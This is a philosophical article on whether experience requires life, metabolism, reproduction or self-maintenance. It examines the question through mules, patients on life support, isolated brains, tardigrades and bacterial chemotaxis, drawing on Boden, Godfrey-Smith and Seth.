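# Reproduction, metabolism and self-maintenance as conditions for experience: the hard cases, from engines to insect colonies, cities and self-replicating machines

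## What it means for life to be a condition of experience

Several philosophers and scientists hold that only living things can have experiences. Some mean that life as such is required, while others pick out something living things do, such as metabolising (roughly, taking in and using energy and matter) or maintaining their own bodies. Some also include reproduction, because it is part of the usual descriptions of life. Much of the recent writing comes out of the argument over whether computers could be conscious, but the claim also applies to bacteria, bee colonies, companies and nations, where it is much harder to say what follows from it.

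### Experience

In this debate, to say that a thing has experiences means only that there is something it feels like to be that thing. This definition comes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. The neuroscientist Anil Seth illustrates it in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025) with a bat and a stone: it probably feels like something to be a bat and like nothing to be a stone. The feeling need not be an emotion. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of a scraped knee, the sight of a colour and the taste of chocolate.

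"Consciousness" is the more common word for experience. "Sentience" is another, but authors use it differently. Some use it for responsiveness, with no feeling implied, and others only for experiences that are pleasant or unpleasant, which is why Seth avoids it. Seth also separates experience from intelligence, which concerns what a system can do. An ant that learns its way home across a desert behaves intelligently, but this alone doesn't show whether it feels anything.

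### Necessary and sufficient conditions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* (2003) uses a locked front door as an example. Short of breaking in, nobody can open the door without the key, so using the key is a necessary condition of opening it. It may still not be a sufficient condition, meaning one that guarantees the result, because the door will stay shut if somebody has bolted it from the inside.

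To show that life is not necessary for experience, one has to find something that has experience without being alive. A living thing that has no experience shows only that life is not sufficient.

Life could be necessary for experience without guaranteeing it. A steam engine takes in fuel and turns it into work, and hardly anyone thinks that it feels anything. If we count this as metabolism for the sake of argument, the engine is a counterexample to the claim that metabolism guarantees experience. The claim that experience requires metabolism is unaffected, because only a being that has experiences and does not metabolise would refute it. In *In Search of a Biological Crux for AI Consciousness*, the philosopher Bradford Saad (2024) describes what such evidence might look like, using a hypothetical oracle who announces that particles, corporations, stars and the whole universe have experiences.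 Anyone who trusted the oracle would have a reason to give up the idea that experience needs biology.

Life could also be necessary for experience without producing it. Saad points to a possible view on which experience arises from a certain functional organisation, a pattern of causes and effects that might in principle exist in many materials, but only a working brain can in fact produce that pattern. On this view, every conscious being would have a biology, so the requirement would hold, even though experience would not consist in biology. Showing that experience is at bottom a matter of organisation therefore would not show that something lifeless could have it.

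### How strong a "necessary"?

Everything that people confidently credit with experience is alive. In the weakest sense, calling life necessary for experience means only that this pattern holds in every case known so far, which might be an accident. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Laws of Nature* uses two examples to show how an accidental pattern differs from a law. There is no gold sphere a mile across, and there very likely never will be, but one is physically possible. A uranium sphere of that size is physically impossible, because that much uranium would be far above the critical mass at which a chain reaction starts. The question about life is whether lifeless things with experience are merely absent, like the gold sphere, or impossible, like the uranium one.

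A still stronger claim is that life is necessary for experience in every possible world, including those whose laws of nature differ from ours. Few defenders of the biological requirement need to go this far. Saad frames the requirement as one imposed by the laws of nature, arguing that the pressing question is what the laws of our world allow anyone to build. Christian de Weerd, in a 2026 report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, notes that this law-of-nature reading suits people with very different views of the mind. Dualists, who think that experience is something over and above the physical, can accept it, and so can physicalists who think that experiences simply are biological states.

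Different examples count against different versions of these claims. A ghost that thinks and feels without a body, if the idea is coherent, counts against the claim that experience requires life in every possible case, but not against the claim that the laws of nature require it. A nonliving device that physics permits and that would have experiences counts against the claim about laws, even if nobody ever builds it. A single actual subject that was not alive would refute all three claims. The stronger claims are also harder to support. A long record of living subjects establishes what is true so far, but to get from there to a law, somebody has to explain why experience should depend on life. The philosophers Peter Godfrey-Smith and Evan Thompson look for the explanation in what living cells do, and Seth in how brains regulate bodies.

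Authors who sound alike can differ on this point. Campero and colleagues sort objections to consciousness in digital computers into three groups by strength. The mildest say that experience depends on something other than computation, the next that the right organisation would be very hard to achieve in a computer, and the strongest that consciousness in a computer is impossible. They place Thompson's appeal to self-producing life in the first group and Seth's view in the second, so they read neither as a proof of impossibility.

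### Who decides whether a thing has experiences?

Directly checking which things have experiences would settle much of the question of whether experience requires life, but nobody can do it. *Tests for consciousness in humans and beyond* (Bayne, Seth and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the tests that scientists have proposed and found that the hardest problem is how to validate them. We have no independent way to find out whether the members of a target group are conscious, and if we had one, we would not need the tests.

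Bayne and colleagues discuss a test for patients who cannot move or speak. Researchers ask the patient to imagine playing tennis, or walking through the rooms of a house, and record the brain's activity. If it resembles that of healthy people following the same instruction, the researchers conclude that the patient is conscious. This is good evidence in human patients, but many machines also follow instructions, and Bayne and colleagues think it would be implausible to treat that as reliable evidence of experience in them. A test's false positive rate depends on the population, and measuring it in a new population requires already knowing which of its members are conscious.

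Appealing to a theory of consciousness does not easily settle the hard cases. Bayne and colleagues count at least 22 theories that researchers take seriously, and the number appears to be growing. A theory must also be tested by whether it gets particular cases right, so somebody must judge those cases first. We can start with cases that nobody disputes, chiefly human beings who can report what they feel, but we then have to justify applying the theory to creatures unlike us.

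They propose that researchers work outwards in stages, first comparing several tests in people who can report their experiences, then extending the tests to neighbouring groups such as sleepers, infants and patients with brain injuries, and only later to stranger candidates. Both the tests and the theory would be corrected along the way. They compare this with the thermometer, which people first built by relying on what felt hot and cold, and later trusted enough to correct those feelings.

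The comparison is encouraging for infants and perhaps for octopuses, but it helps less with the cases that matter most to the dispute about life. Bayne and colleagues place lumps of cultured brain tissue, and small artificial organisms assembled from animal cells, far from the undisputed cases, and a beehive or a city must lie even further away. Early users of thermometers could agree that boiling water is hotter than ice, but researchers have no similar point of agreement about cities to start from.

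Arguments about strange cases tend to stall because each side uses its own criterion for experience to judge the case that was supposed to test that criterion. For example, a critic says that a nation with the right internal organisation would have experiences despite having no metabolism of its own, so metabolism is unnecessary. A defender of the metabolism requirement answers that the nation has no experiences because it has no metabolism. Such a case can still persuade someone who is surer about whether the thing in question has experiences than about the criterion. The engine is useful for this reason, since almost everyone believes that it feels nothing, though that is also an inference.

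### Reproduction and metabolism

People can also disagree about whether a thing meets the condition, because the conditions have several meanings. The philosopher Margaret Boden (1998), in *Is Metabolism Necessary?*, observes that life has no universally agreed definition, and lists the properties that people normally mention: self-organisation, emergence, autonomy, growth, development, reproduction, adaptation, responsiveness and metabolism.

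Reproduction, the production of new individuals by existing ones, is on that list as a mark of life, but it has no direct connection with feeling. It is a condition of experience only if whatever has experiences is alive and whatever is alive can reproduce. Both premises are open to doubt. Boden reports that the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela rejected the second, arguing that a thing has to exist as a unit before it can make another of its kind. The earliest cells may have kept themselves going without being able to divide. The first reproduction might then have been an accident, in which some outside force broke a cell in two and each part carried on by itself.

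Metabolism has a better claim to matter, but Boden finds three senses in the word.

Something metabolises in the weak sense if it needs energy to exist. The "creatures" in Tierra, a virtual world designed by the botanist Tom Ray, are strings of computer code that copy themselves and compete for memory. They metabolise in this sense because they vanish when the computer loses power.

The middle sense adds a store of energy that belongs to the individual and powers its behaviour. Around 1950 Grey Walter built two small robots, the "tortoises" Elmer and Elsie, which moved around the floor on battery power and stopped from time to time to recharge. They had their own energy to use, but they did not make their own bodies.

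Metabolism, in the strong sense that biologists use, is an organism's use of energy and matter to build and maintain its body. A living cell constantly makes the molecules it consists of, converts energy from outside into a chemical form that its other processes can use, stores the surplus, and gets rid of waste.

"Experience requires metabolism" is therefore three different claims, depending on the sense of "metabolism". In the weak sense, the requirement excludes hardly anything, since any physical process that gave rise to experience would presumably need energy. In the strong sense, it excludes every robot that runs on a battery and cannot grow its own parts. The more the requirement excludes, the more possible counterexamples it has. A robot tortoise that felt something would refute the strong version but not the middle one. Boden argues that metabolism in the strong sense is essential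 to life. Extending that conclusion to experience requires the same additional premise that the argument about reproduction needed.

### Autopoiesis

Autopoiesis, literally "self-making", is close to strong metabolism. Maturana and Varela introduced the term for what they took to be the organisation of all living things. They define an autopoietic system as a network of processes that produces components. These components continually regenerate the network through their interactions, and they set the boundary that makes the system a distinct unit in space. In *Autopoiesis and Cognition* (1980), Maturana and Varela call autopoiesis in physical space both necessary and sufficient for a system to be living.

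Boden describes a computer model, published by Milan Zeleny in 1977, that illustrates the idea. Simulated particles drift on a grid. When a catalyst meets two units of raw material, it turns them into a link. Links bond into chains, and a chain can close on itself to form a membrane. Raw material passes through the membrane, but catalysts and loose links cannot get out, so production continues inside. When part of the membrane decays, the broken chain can bond again and close the gap. Zeleny, Maturana and Varela did not think the simulation was alive, because nothing in it makes a physical body.

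Seth contrasts the cell with a car factory, which turns materials into cars but does not make itself.

Autopoiesis and strong metabolism can each occur without the other, mainly because Maturana and Varela put so much emphasis on the boundary. If chemists ran a cell's metabolic reactions in a test tube, the system would not be autopoietic, because the glass, not the reactions, would hold it together. Maturana and Varela also allow no interruptions, since they consider a system dead once it loses its autopoiesis. Boden allows metabolism to pause, and would count a frozen spore as living as long as its metabolism could start again. Autopoiesis and strong metabolism are both special cases of self-maintenance, which covers any activity by which a system keeps itself in existence against damage and decay.

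### Biological naturalism

Seth's version of biological naturalism is the best-known current statement of the view that experience requires life. It holds that only living systems can be conscious, though some of them may not be. This separates it from biopsychism, which holds that every living thing has some experience. A bacterium that felt nothing would refute biopsychism but not biological naturalism. Seth also allows that living systems might be made of something other than carbon.

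Other authors use the same name for a looser claim. De Weerd distinguishes the thesis that a conscious thing must be alive from the thesis that it must have some particular biological property, which a thing might conceivably have without being alive. Saad's requirement that whatever has an experience must have a biological state is of the looser kind. Johannes Kleiner argues in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, a commentary on Seth's article, that many of the properties Seth connects with life may be unique to living things only for now, and that engineers could build some of them into machines. A defender who stands by those properties may soon have to call certain machines alive, while one who keeps switching to whatever machines still lack has a criterion that no machine could ever test. Kleiner's objection is fair, and it applies equally to anyone who changes the definition of life each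 time a beehive or a company would otherwise meet it.

The two theses have different implications for reproduction. If a conscious thing must be alive, and life includes the ability to reproduce, then nothing that lacks this ability has experiences. If consciousness instead requires a particular biological property, somebody would have to argue that reproduction is that property. Reproduction is not among De Weerd's examples of the properties biological naturalists usually appeal to, which are autopoiesis, metabolism and the electrical influence of neurons on their neighbours.

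## Sterile animals and patients on life support

Hardly anyone doubts that mules, childless adults and patients on ventilators have experiences, so they are good tests of what experience requires. If one of them fails to meet a proposed condition, that condition isn't necessary for experience. Someone defending the condition can't reply that a childless adult with a headache feels nothing, as they might reply about a beehive.

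### Mules and childless people

A mule is the offspring of a male donkey and a mare, and with rare exceptions it is sterile. In most other ways, including its brain and senses, it resembles its parents. *Mule cognition* (2009) compared six mules with six ponies and six donkeys on a task that required learning which of two visual stimuli was the correct choice. An animal had learned a pair once it chose correctly in at least nine of a session's 12 trials, three sessions in a row. Over 25 sessions the mules did significantly better than either parent species. Six animals per group is a small sample, and learning to tell two stimuli apart doesn't prove that an animal feels anything. Still, there is no sign that the sterility comes with a mental loss, and our reasons for crediting horses and donkeys with experience apply equally to mules.

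People are an even clearer case because they can tell us what they feel. Many adults never have children, and some have been infertile since birth. If experience required having reproduced, parents would have felt nothing before their first child was born, and if it required the ability to reproduce, a man would stop feeling anything after a vasectomy.

Eric Schwitzgebel's *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* (2014) extends the point from individuals to the whole species. Materialism here is the view that people have experiences because of how the matter they are made of is organised. Schwitzgebel considers the objection that a nation cannot be conscious because it is not an organism and doesn't reproduce. Schwitzgebel replies partly that nations do reproduce in a way, by splitting, but also questions why reproduction should matter. Human beings might one day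 vastly extend their lives and stop having children while their brains and behaviour stayed much the same, and it is hard to believe that they would no longer be conscious.

The argument assumes that people whose brains and behaviour stay much the same will still have experiences. Someone who thinks experience depends on living matter can accept this, because the brains in the story are as alive as ours. Anyone who rejects the conclusion would have to explain how the absence of future births could change what a person feels now.

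### Repairing the condition

A defender of the reproduction condition could loosen it to include mules and childless people by requiring only that a conscious being belong to a species that reproduces. Boden discusses the corresponding proposal about life, on which an individual is alive only if it belongs to a self-reproducing species that has evolved. A worker bee at least belongs to a colony that reproduces, but the status of mules is in doubt because they do not breed more mules.

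Boden also finds it odd to put a condition for being alive outside the organism. Such a condition is even odder for experience. Suppose a disease made everyone on Earth infertile except one couple on a remote island. With such a condition, billions of people would stop feeling anything on the day the couple became infertile too, although nothing had changed in their own bodies.

Making evolution part of the condition raises further problems. Boden points out that the basic example of a living thing would then be an evolving population rather than a lion or an oak tree, and that a population that had stopped evolving would be dormant at best. Boden still keeps evolution provisionally on the list of life's marks because it explains so much in biology. That is a weak reason to make it a condition of experience as well. Evolution explains how animals came to have brains that feel, but it doesn't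 follow that each animal must belong to an evolving population to feel.

Another proposal requires only descent from ancestors that reproduced. Mules have parents, and so would the last generation of human beings, so there is no known counterexample. The usual imaginary counterexample is the philosopher Donald Davidson's Swampman, a physical replica of a living man that forms by chance when lightning strikes a swamp. Swampman has no parents and no childhood. Schwitzgebel reports that some philosophers argue that if Swampman made the sounds of a remark about the swamp's humidity, they would mean nothing, because he has never learned a language and has no evolutionary history.

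That argument is about meaning, but one could extend it to experience. If what a brain state feels like depends on what it represents, and its history determines what it represents, then perhaps Swampman feels nothing. But that history need not include reproduction. After a year in which he learned people's names and burned his hand on a stove, Swampman would have a past of his own, though still no ancestors. If learning is enough to give him experiences, then experience doesn't require descent. If it isn't enough, a defender of the argument has to say that he feels nothing when he pulls his burned hand away and screams, while a man whose body matches his molecule for molecule is in agony. Nobody can check whether he feels pain, so this doesn't refute the argument, but I think few people would accept that he feels nothing unless they already held a historical theory of the mind.

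Boden's objection about creationism also applies here. If evolution were part of the meaning of "life", the false claim that God created each species separately would be self-contradictory, and biologists would not need evidence against it. If experience required descent from earlier organisms, it would likewise be self-contradictory to say that a first pair of specially created horses felt the sun on their backs.

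Requiring only that a conscious being was once able to reproduce would include people who have had a vasectomy or gone through menopause. It would still exclude young children and, more seriously, mules and people who have been infertile since birth. It is also unclear why an ability that someone lost 30 years ago should affect whether their knee hurts today.

The remaining proposal concerns the body's cells. A mule cannot reproduce as an animal, but it grew from a single cell, and its cells are still reproducing by division. Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Individuals*, calls a cell a simple reproducer because it contains the machinery for making another cell, and an animal a collective reproducer because it consists of many such cells. Citing the biologists Austin Burt and Robert Trivers, Godfrey-Smith says that about a trillion cell divisions occur in a human body each day.

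The condition that a being's cells must divide has no known counterexample, but it fits poorly with how the brain works. Most nerve cells in an adult never divide again, and these are the cells with the clearest connection to experience. Cell division also takes hours, while a twinge of pain can be over in a second. In an adult mule, cell division mainly replaces lost cells. This is a form of self-maintenance, so relying on cell division in effect gives up reproduction as a separate condition.

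There is also no sharp line between reproduction and growth. The biologist Daniel Janzen argued in 1977 that when an aphid produces genetically identical daughters, it has only grown, and that mother and daughters are scattered parts of one individual. Godfrey-Smith rejects this, partly because it implies that bacteria do not normally reproduce when they divide. If aphids feel anything, it would be strange for that to depend on whether Janzen or Godfrey-Smith is right.

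### The two sides of life

Godfrey-Smith's *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism* divides life into two sides. One is metabolism, in which living things take in energy and materials and use them to keep their organisation from decaying. The other is reproduction and evolution. The two usually occur together because reproduction requires a controlled supply of energy, and because metabolisms become more complex and orderly through evolution. When a metabolising system multiplies, each improvement spreads to many descendants, any of which can improve further.

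Reproduction and metabolism don't always occur together. A virus has no metabolism, and it reproduces by entering a cell and inducing it to copy the virus's genetic material and make protein coats for new viruses. A mule metabolises throughout its life but usually leaves no descendants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Life* notes that NASA's working definition of life, "a self-sustaining chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution", might include viruses while excluding mules. This may be harmless in a search for life on other planets, but it would be the wrong way round as a guide to experience, since a mule shows every sign of feeling that a horse does and a virus shows none.

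The same entry suggests that people who doubt that life has a single definition might speak of "metabolic life" and "evolutionary life" instead of just "life". "Experience requires life" would then be two claims, one about each kind of life. Mules refute the evolutionary claim, at least if it means that each conscious being has to reproduce, but they are no evidence against the metabolic one.

Godfrey-Smith thinks metabolism, rather than reproduction, is what matters for the mind. A metabolising system controls its boundary and seeks or avoids certain states in order to keep going. Godfrey-Smith calls such a system a subject in a minimal sense, but thinks experience also needs richer forms of sensing and action. None of this requires the individual to reproduce. *Individuals* describes organisms as essentially things that persist, and only contingently things that reproduce.

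On that description, even a fertile person may not reproduce as a unit. Gut bacteria are important to human metabolism, and many of them come from the surroundings rather than from a person's parents. If the metabolising unit is the person together with the bacteria, that unit has no offspring, because the person and the bacteria reproduce separately and a new combination forms in every generation.

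Reproduction may still have been necessary for experience to arise, because evolution requires reproduction and brains would almost certainly not exist without evolution. Sterile animals are not evidence against this claim, which is about how beings with experiences came to exist, not what each of them must be able to do.

### Patients on life support

No conscious being is known to have lost self-maintenance entirely, but many hospital patients have lost a good deal of it. A ventilator pushes air into the lungs of someone whose muscles cannot draw it in, and a dialysis machine removes waste and excess water from the blood of someone whose kidneys have failed. Dialysis patients are usually awake during treatment and can say what they feel, as can many people who depend on a ventilator because of a spinal injury.

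Patients on ventilators or dialysis can still have experiences, although they cannot keep themselves alive unaided. The self-maintenance condition is therefore false if it requires that ability. But these patients still metabolise in Boden's strong sense. A ventilator moves oxygen into the lungs, and the patient's cells use it to release the energy with which they build and repair themselves. Much of the waste that a dialysis machine removes comes from the patient's own metabolism. These cases are therefore compatible with the claim that experience requires a body with metabolising cells.

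Boden does not count artificial body parts as strictly alive, because the body's metabolism neither made them nor maintains them. This applies to a pacemaker, which controls a muscle without its owner noticing, to a cochlear implant, which supplies sounds that its owner can use, and even to an artificial hand that a practised user may come to feel is part of the body. By the same reasoning, a dialysis machine does a job for a living body but is not a living part of it.

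Healthy people also depend on outside help. *Varieties of living things* criticises using autonomy to separate the living from the nonliving, because even large animals depend on symbiotic associations with many other organisms. We also rely on plants and other photosynthesising organisms for oxygen. A patient on a ventilator depends on more things, and on things that can break down suddenly, but this is a difference of degree. Anyone who says that experience requires unaided self-maintenance must explain how much help is too much. They would also have to set the limit so that it doesn't rule out experience in patients who can talk.

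The condition could also apply either to the whole body or to its cells. Boden explains that Maturana and Varela regard the human body as a higher-level autopoietic system made of cells that are themselves autopoietic. The body of a patient in intensive care might not qualify as a whole, even though nearly all of its cells still do. The claim that autopoiesis is necessary for experience is therefore easier to defend if it requires only that the cells be autopoietic.

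These cases pose more of a challenge to Seth's emphasis on how brains regulate bodies, because a machine that sets a patient's breathing rate takes over some of that regulation. But the brain still influences the heartbeat, body temperature and hormones, so ventilated patients only partly test his view. A full test would need a living brain with no body to regulate.

### Isolated brains

Vrselja, Daniele and colleagues at Yale University came close to creating one in *Restoration of brain circulation and cellular functions hours postmortem* (2019). They obtained the brains of young pigs slaughtered for food. Four hours after death, they connected each brain's arteries to a system of pumps and filters, which circulated a blood substitute through the brain at body temperature for six hours. The fluid contained haemoglobin to carry oxygen, drugs to limit cell death, and drugs to block the activity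 of neurons. The team used about 300 brains, including those on which it developed the method, and treated 32 with the finished version. It compared these with brains given a control fluid, brains left untreated until ten hours after death, and brains examined one hour after death.

The untreated brains and those given the control fluid deteriorated badly. In the treated brains, fluid flowed through the smallest vessels again, and fewer cells showed signs of dying. These brains consumed oxygen at rates comparable to those in living animals, though they used more glucose than normal. The team later cut slices from the hippocampus and found that neurons in them could still fire. But electrodes on the surface of the whole brain never recorded any overall electrical activity.

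So brain cells were metabolising, with pumps and filters replacing the heart, lungs and kidneys, but there was no sign of the organised activity that accompanies awareness. This is some evidence that metabolism in a brain is not sufficient for experience, though it does not test whether metabolism is necessary. The evidence about sufficiency is weakened by the use of drugs that block neurons, which may have helped to suppress this activity. Preparing the slices washed these drugs out, which might explain why the neurons in them could fire. Vrselja and colleagues had anaesthetics ready, and were prepared to cool the brains, in case widespread activity returned and brought suffering with it. In 2022 the same laboratory extended the approach to whole pigs an hour after cardiac arrest, and again restored some cellular functions in several organs.

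To treat severe epilepsy, surgeons sometimes disconnect diseased cortex, the brain's outer layer, from the rest of the brain. In this operation, called a hemispherotomy, they often disconnect a whole hemisphere. The tissue stays alive in the skull, with its blood supply intact. The patient remains conscious and can report it, because the other hemisphere still works. The disconnected cortex cannot send signals out or receive any from the body, except smell in some cases, so it cannot report any experiences it might have.

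In *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*, Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025) studied ten children who had had such operations. The surgery disconnected an entire hemisphere in seven of them and a large region at the back and side of the brain in the other three. The researchers analysed scalp recordings of the children's brain activity, made while they were awake, before surgery and again six months to three years after it. They measured how steeply the signal's power falls from slow rhythms to fast ones, because the fall is steeper in deep sleep and under anaesthesia than when awake.

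After surgery the fall became steeper in the disconnected cortex of all ten children. The team compared the results with recordings from 44 children without neurological abnormalities, who were awake for part of the session and asleep for the rest. Activity in the disconnected cortex resembled that of children in deep sleep, and in nine of the ten patients its values lay outside the waking range. Activity in the other hemisphere resembled that of awake children. The disconnected cortex did not fully match normal sleep, because its slow waves were smaller and longer than usual. It also lacked sleep spindles, brief bursts of activity that depend on the thalamus, a deeper structure.

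Colombo and colleagues conclude provisionally that awareness in the disconnected cortex is absent or reduced. An earlier brain-imaging study had found that networks associated with daydreaming remained intact there, which raised the possibility of an "island of awareness", a region that might have something like dreams without any contact with the world. But these networks can also persist in coma and under anaesthesia. Slow waves, in turn, do not prove that awareness is absent. In one large survey, people reported no experience in about 70 percent of cases during the deepest stage of non-REM sleep, and some experience in the rest. People with Angelman syndrome, a genetic condition, can be conscious despite strong slow waves.

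The disconnected cortex stays alive for years but no longer helps to regulate the body. If it has no experience, then living human cortex is not enough for experience, which also needs certain patterns of activity or connections to the rest of the brain. If it dreams, a system can be conscious without helping to maintain a body at the time. Seth, who took part in the study, could reply that this cortex developed in a brain that did regulate a body, but the requirement would then concern the system's past. Neither case would be an example of experience without metabolism, because the cortex is still alive.

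### Suspended animation

Some living things can stop metabolising, or nearly stop. Hibernating animals breathe and excrete at a very low rate. Seeds and spores can lie frozen or buried for centuries, and Boden leaves open whether any metabolism continues in them. Tardigrades, eight-legged animals about half a millimetre long, are more relevant to experience because they have a small brain. When their surroundings dry out, many species shrivel into a barrel shape, and biologists can detect little or no metabolism in them. When water returns, they may soon walk again.

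It is far from certain that an active tardigrade has even simple experiences. Even if it does, this would refute the claim that experience requires metabolism only if the animal still felt something while dry, and there is no reason to think it does.

The dried animal is more awkward for Maturana and Varela, who hold that a living system dies when its autopoiesis stops. If every process in the tardigrade has stopped, the revived animal must be a new living thing. Likewise, if doctors could one day freeze a person completely and thaw them out, the person who woke up would be a different person, despite having all the old memories. Boden avoids this result because she allows metabolism to pause as long as it can restart.

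But the ability to restart metabolism is too weak a condition for experience. It would allow a completely frozen brain to be in pain, because that brain might still be alive in Boden's sense. Feeling pain happens over time, and nothing is happening in the frozen brain. Someone who thinks metabolism matters to experience should therefore say that it must continue throughout the experience.

It is less clear which parts of metabolism are necessary. Vrselja and colleagues note that when blood stops reaching the brain, consciousness disappears within seconds, along with the brain's oxygen reserves and overall electrical activity, while its stores of glucose and ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with usable energy, last for minutes. Experience therefore stops before the cells have used up their fuel. This fits the view that metabolism is necessary, but it equally fits the view that only the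 electrical activity matters and metabolism happens to be how brains power it.

Strong metabolism also includes building and repairing the body, which is mostly slower than thinking or feeling. If a person's neurons stopped making new proteins for one minute but kept firing normally, the person would probably not notice. Anyone who thinks bodily repair is necessary for experience at every moment needs to explain why.

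Godfrey-Smith's partial answer is that brains do not separate upkeep from signalling. Nitric oxide, a small molecule that affects how connections between neurons change, spreads among neurons, blood vessels and the brain's supporting cells. A neuron that receives the same stimulus several times responds a little differently each time, because its own activity has altered it. These facts are good evidence that metabolism affects what brains do from moment to moment. They do not show that metabolism is necessary for feeling, and hospital patients cannot settle that either, because all of them are still metabolising.

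## Bacteria and other single cells

A bacterium such as *Escherichia coli* meets all the proposed conditions. It metabolises in each of Boden's three senses, makes and repairs the membrane around it, and reproduces by dividing in two. If these conditions together guaranteed experience, bacteria would have experiences. Some biologists and philosophers accept that they do, and those who disagree have to explain what a bacterium lacks.

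### How a bacterium finds food

*E. coli* swims with long filaments called flagella. According to *A Multi-Scale Approach to Modeling E. coli Chemotaxis*, a cell typically has between one and eight of them, and a motor in the cell membrane turns each one about 100 times a second. When all the flagella turn counterclockwise, they form a bundle that pushes the cell forward in a "run". When one turns clockwise, it leaves the bundle and the cell "tumbles", ending up facing in a random direction.

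Chemotaxis is movement towards or away from a chemical. *E. coli* cannot aim at food, because it doesn't control which way it faces after a tumble, but it can run for longer when conditions are improving. *Rhizobial Chemotaxis and Motility Systems at Work in the Soil* explains that a swimming bacterium is too small to sense a difference in concentration between its two ends, so it detects improvement by comparing the concentration now with the concentration shortly before. *Individual bacterial cells can use spatial sensing of chemical gradients* reports that some bacteria that crawl over surfaces can sense such a difference.

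The chemistry behind the comparison is well understood. Receptors in the membrane control an enzyme called CheA, which attaches phosphate to a small protein, CheY. CheY carrying phosphate drifts to the motors and makes them more likely to turn clockwise, which makes the cell tumble. When a nutrient binds to the receptors, CheA becomes less active, less CheY carries phosphate, and the cell keeps running.

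Other enzymes add methyl groups to the receptors or remove them until CheA returns to its usual level of activity, as *Escherichia coli Remodels the Chemotaxis Pathway for Swarming* describes. Without this adjustment, the cell would keep running wherever food was plentiful, even while swimming away from the richest spot. The methyl groups act as a short-term memory because they reflect the concentration of a few seconds ago, which the cell can compare with the current one. While the concentration is rising, methylation lags behind and the run continues. If the concentration falls, the cell tumbles sooner. *Temporal comparisons in bacterial chemotaxis* (1986) found that mutants without this methylation system still responded to the past second's concentration but did not make the short-term comparison.

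*Drift velocity of bacterial chemotaxis in dynamic chemical environments* expresses the cell's memory as a function R(t), the weight that a concentration sensed *t* seconds ago has in the cell's present behaviour. In this model the memory lasts four times as long as an average run. The weights are positive for the more recent half of that period and negative for the older half, and they add up to zero (∫R(t)dt = 0). A constant concentration therefore has no effect, so a cell would tumble about as often in a uniformly rich broth as in a uniformly poor one. Yet the system is very sensitive to change, and *An Agent-Based Model of Signal Transduction in Bacterial Chemotaxis* puts the smallest detectable change in the number of occupied receptors at about one part in a thousand.

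### Why a cell has a point of view and a camera does not

Godfrey-Smith calls chemotaxis "proto-cognitive", meaning that the cell senses events and responds to them in a way that helps keep it alive. Bacteria also do this by switching genes on and off. Several signals may act together on a gene, and biologists can describe their combined effect using "and", "or" and "not", much as engineers describe a circuit.

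A digital camera senses and computes, as a bacterium does, but it doesn't maintain a metabolism or control its own boundary. Godfrey-Smith is interested in this difference rather than in the bacterium's resemblance to a circuit. An overexposed picture is bad for the photographer but doesn't affect whether the camera continues to exist, whereas a bacterium that swims into a toxin may die. The bacterium seeks some states and avoids others on its own behalf, and in this sense it has a point of view.

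Perhaps a cell could metabolise without responding to outside signals if its surroundings were easy enough. Godfrey-Smith leaves the question open but reports that, as far as he knows, every bacterial genome sequenced so far has at least one gene for responding to such signals. Even *Carsonella*, which lives inside the cells of sap-sucking insects and has only 182 genes, has one. But *Carsonella* cannot make its own membrane and may be better regarded as part of the insect's cell.

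The cell has a point of view, and is a subject, only in Godfrey-Smith's minimal sense, which doesn't imply that it feels anything. In *Living and Experiencing*, Jablonka and Ginsburg likewise think that every organism is a subject but that many have no mental states, and they complain that there is no good word for this. In *The Metaphysics of Living Consciousness*, Anne Sophie Meincke (2023) objects that a subject without experience makes little sense, because a subject must have objects that it in some way experiences. Whether she is right seems to depend on what "subject" means. If it only means something that regulates itself and responds to its surroundings, a subject can feel nothing without contradiction.

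### The molecular storm

Godfrey-Smith's case for metabolism begins with the physical conditions inside cells. In 1714 the philosopher Gottfried Leibniz asked readers to imagine a thinking machine enlarged to the size of a mill. A visitor inside would see parts pushing one another, but nothing that explained a perception. Leibniz concluded that no mechanism could explain perception.

Inside a cell, at a scale of nanometres (millionths of a millimetre), molecules never stop moving. Water molecules hit each larger molecule trillions of times a second, which the biophysicist Peter Hoffmann calls a "molecular storm". The forces on the parts of a cell that make proteins or carry out other tasks are stronger than any those parts can exert, so they work by biasing the random motion around them in useful directions. Bacteria do something similar on a larger scale in chemotaxis, when they bias a random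 walk so that it takes them towards food.

Hoffmann argues that such devices can run entirely by themselves only at this scale. Godfrey-Smith infers that life could hardly have begun among objects the size of familiar machines, though living things might later build artefacts that work differently. He also doubts that there was ever a simple metabolism, because real chemicals have many side reactions and even the simplest known cells involve hundreds of substances. On his account, life began when complex, disorderly chemistry became more orderly.

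The storm is a good reply to Leibniz because it weakens our confidence that we can tell what matter can do by imagining it. It is much weaker as evidence that metabolism produces experience. The storm is as violent in a mushroom as in a human brain, and Godfrey-Smith admits that someone who could watch it would probably be tempted to credit all matter with a mind, which he thinks would be a mistake.

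### What animals add

Godfrey-Smith thinks experience requires richer sensing and action, which he links mainly to animals with nervous systems. Nervous systems probably appeared around 700 million years ago. Cells in plants and sponges can also affect one another's electrical properties, but a neuron has long projections that let it influence a distant cell quickly without affecting all the cells in between.

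The first nervous systems may have done little more than coordinate the animal's own body. Fossils from 635 to 540 million years ago show soft-bodied sea creatures without legs or claws, and little sign that they hunted one another. From about 540 million years ago, in the Cambrian period, some animals had legs, claws and sophisticated eyes, and nervous systems increasingly linked perception to action. Godfrey-Smith thinks it makes sense to treat experience as a matter of degree from this point on, if not earlier. He acknowledges that favouring active animals over quieter ones may be a prejudice.

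The main difficulty is that people often sense and act without experience. The neuroscientists David Milner and Melvyn Goodale distinguish two visual pathways in the brain. One lets us recognise objects and produces visual experience. The other guides movements such as reaching, and can do so even in someone who denies seeing anything. If a person can reach accurately for an object without a visual experience of it, even skilled sensing and action may not be enough for experience. Perhaps experience evolved much later than single cells, along with the brain's ability to build an internal model of the world.

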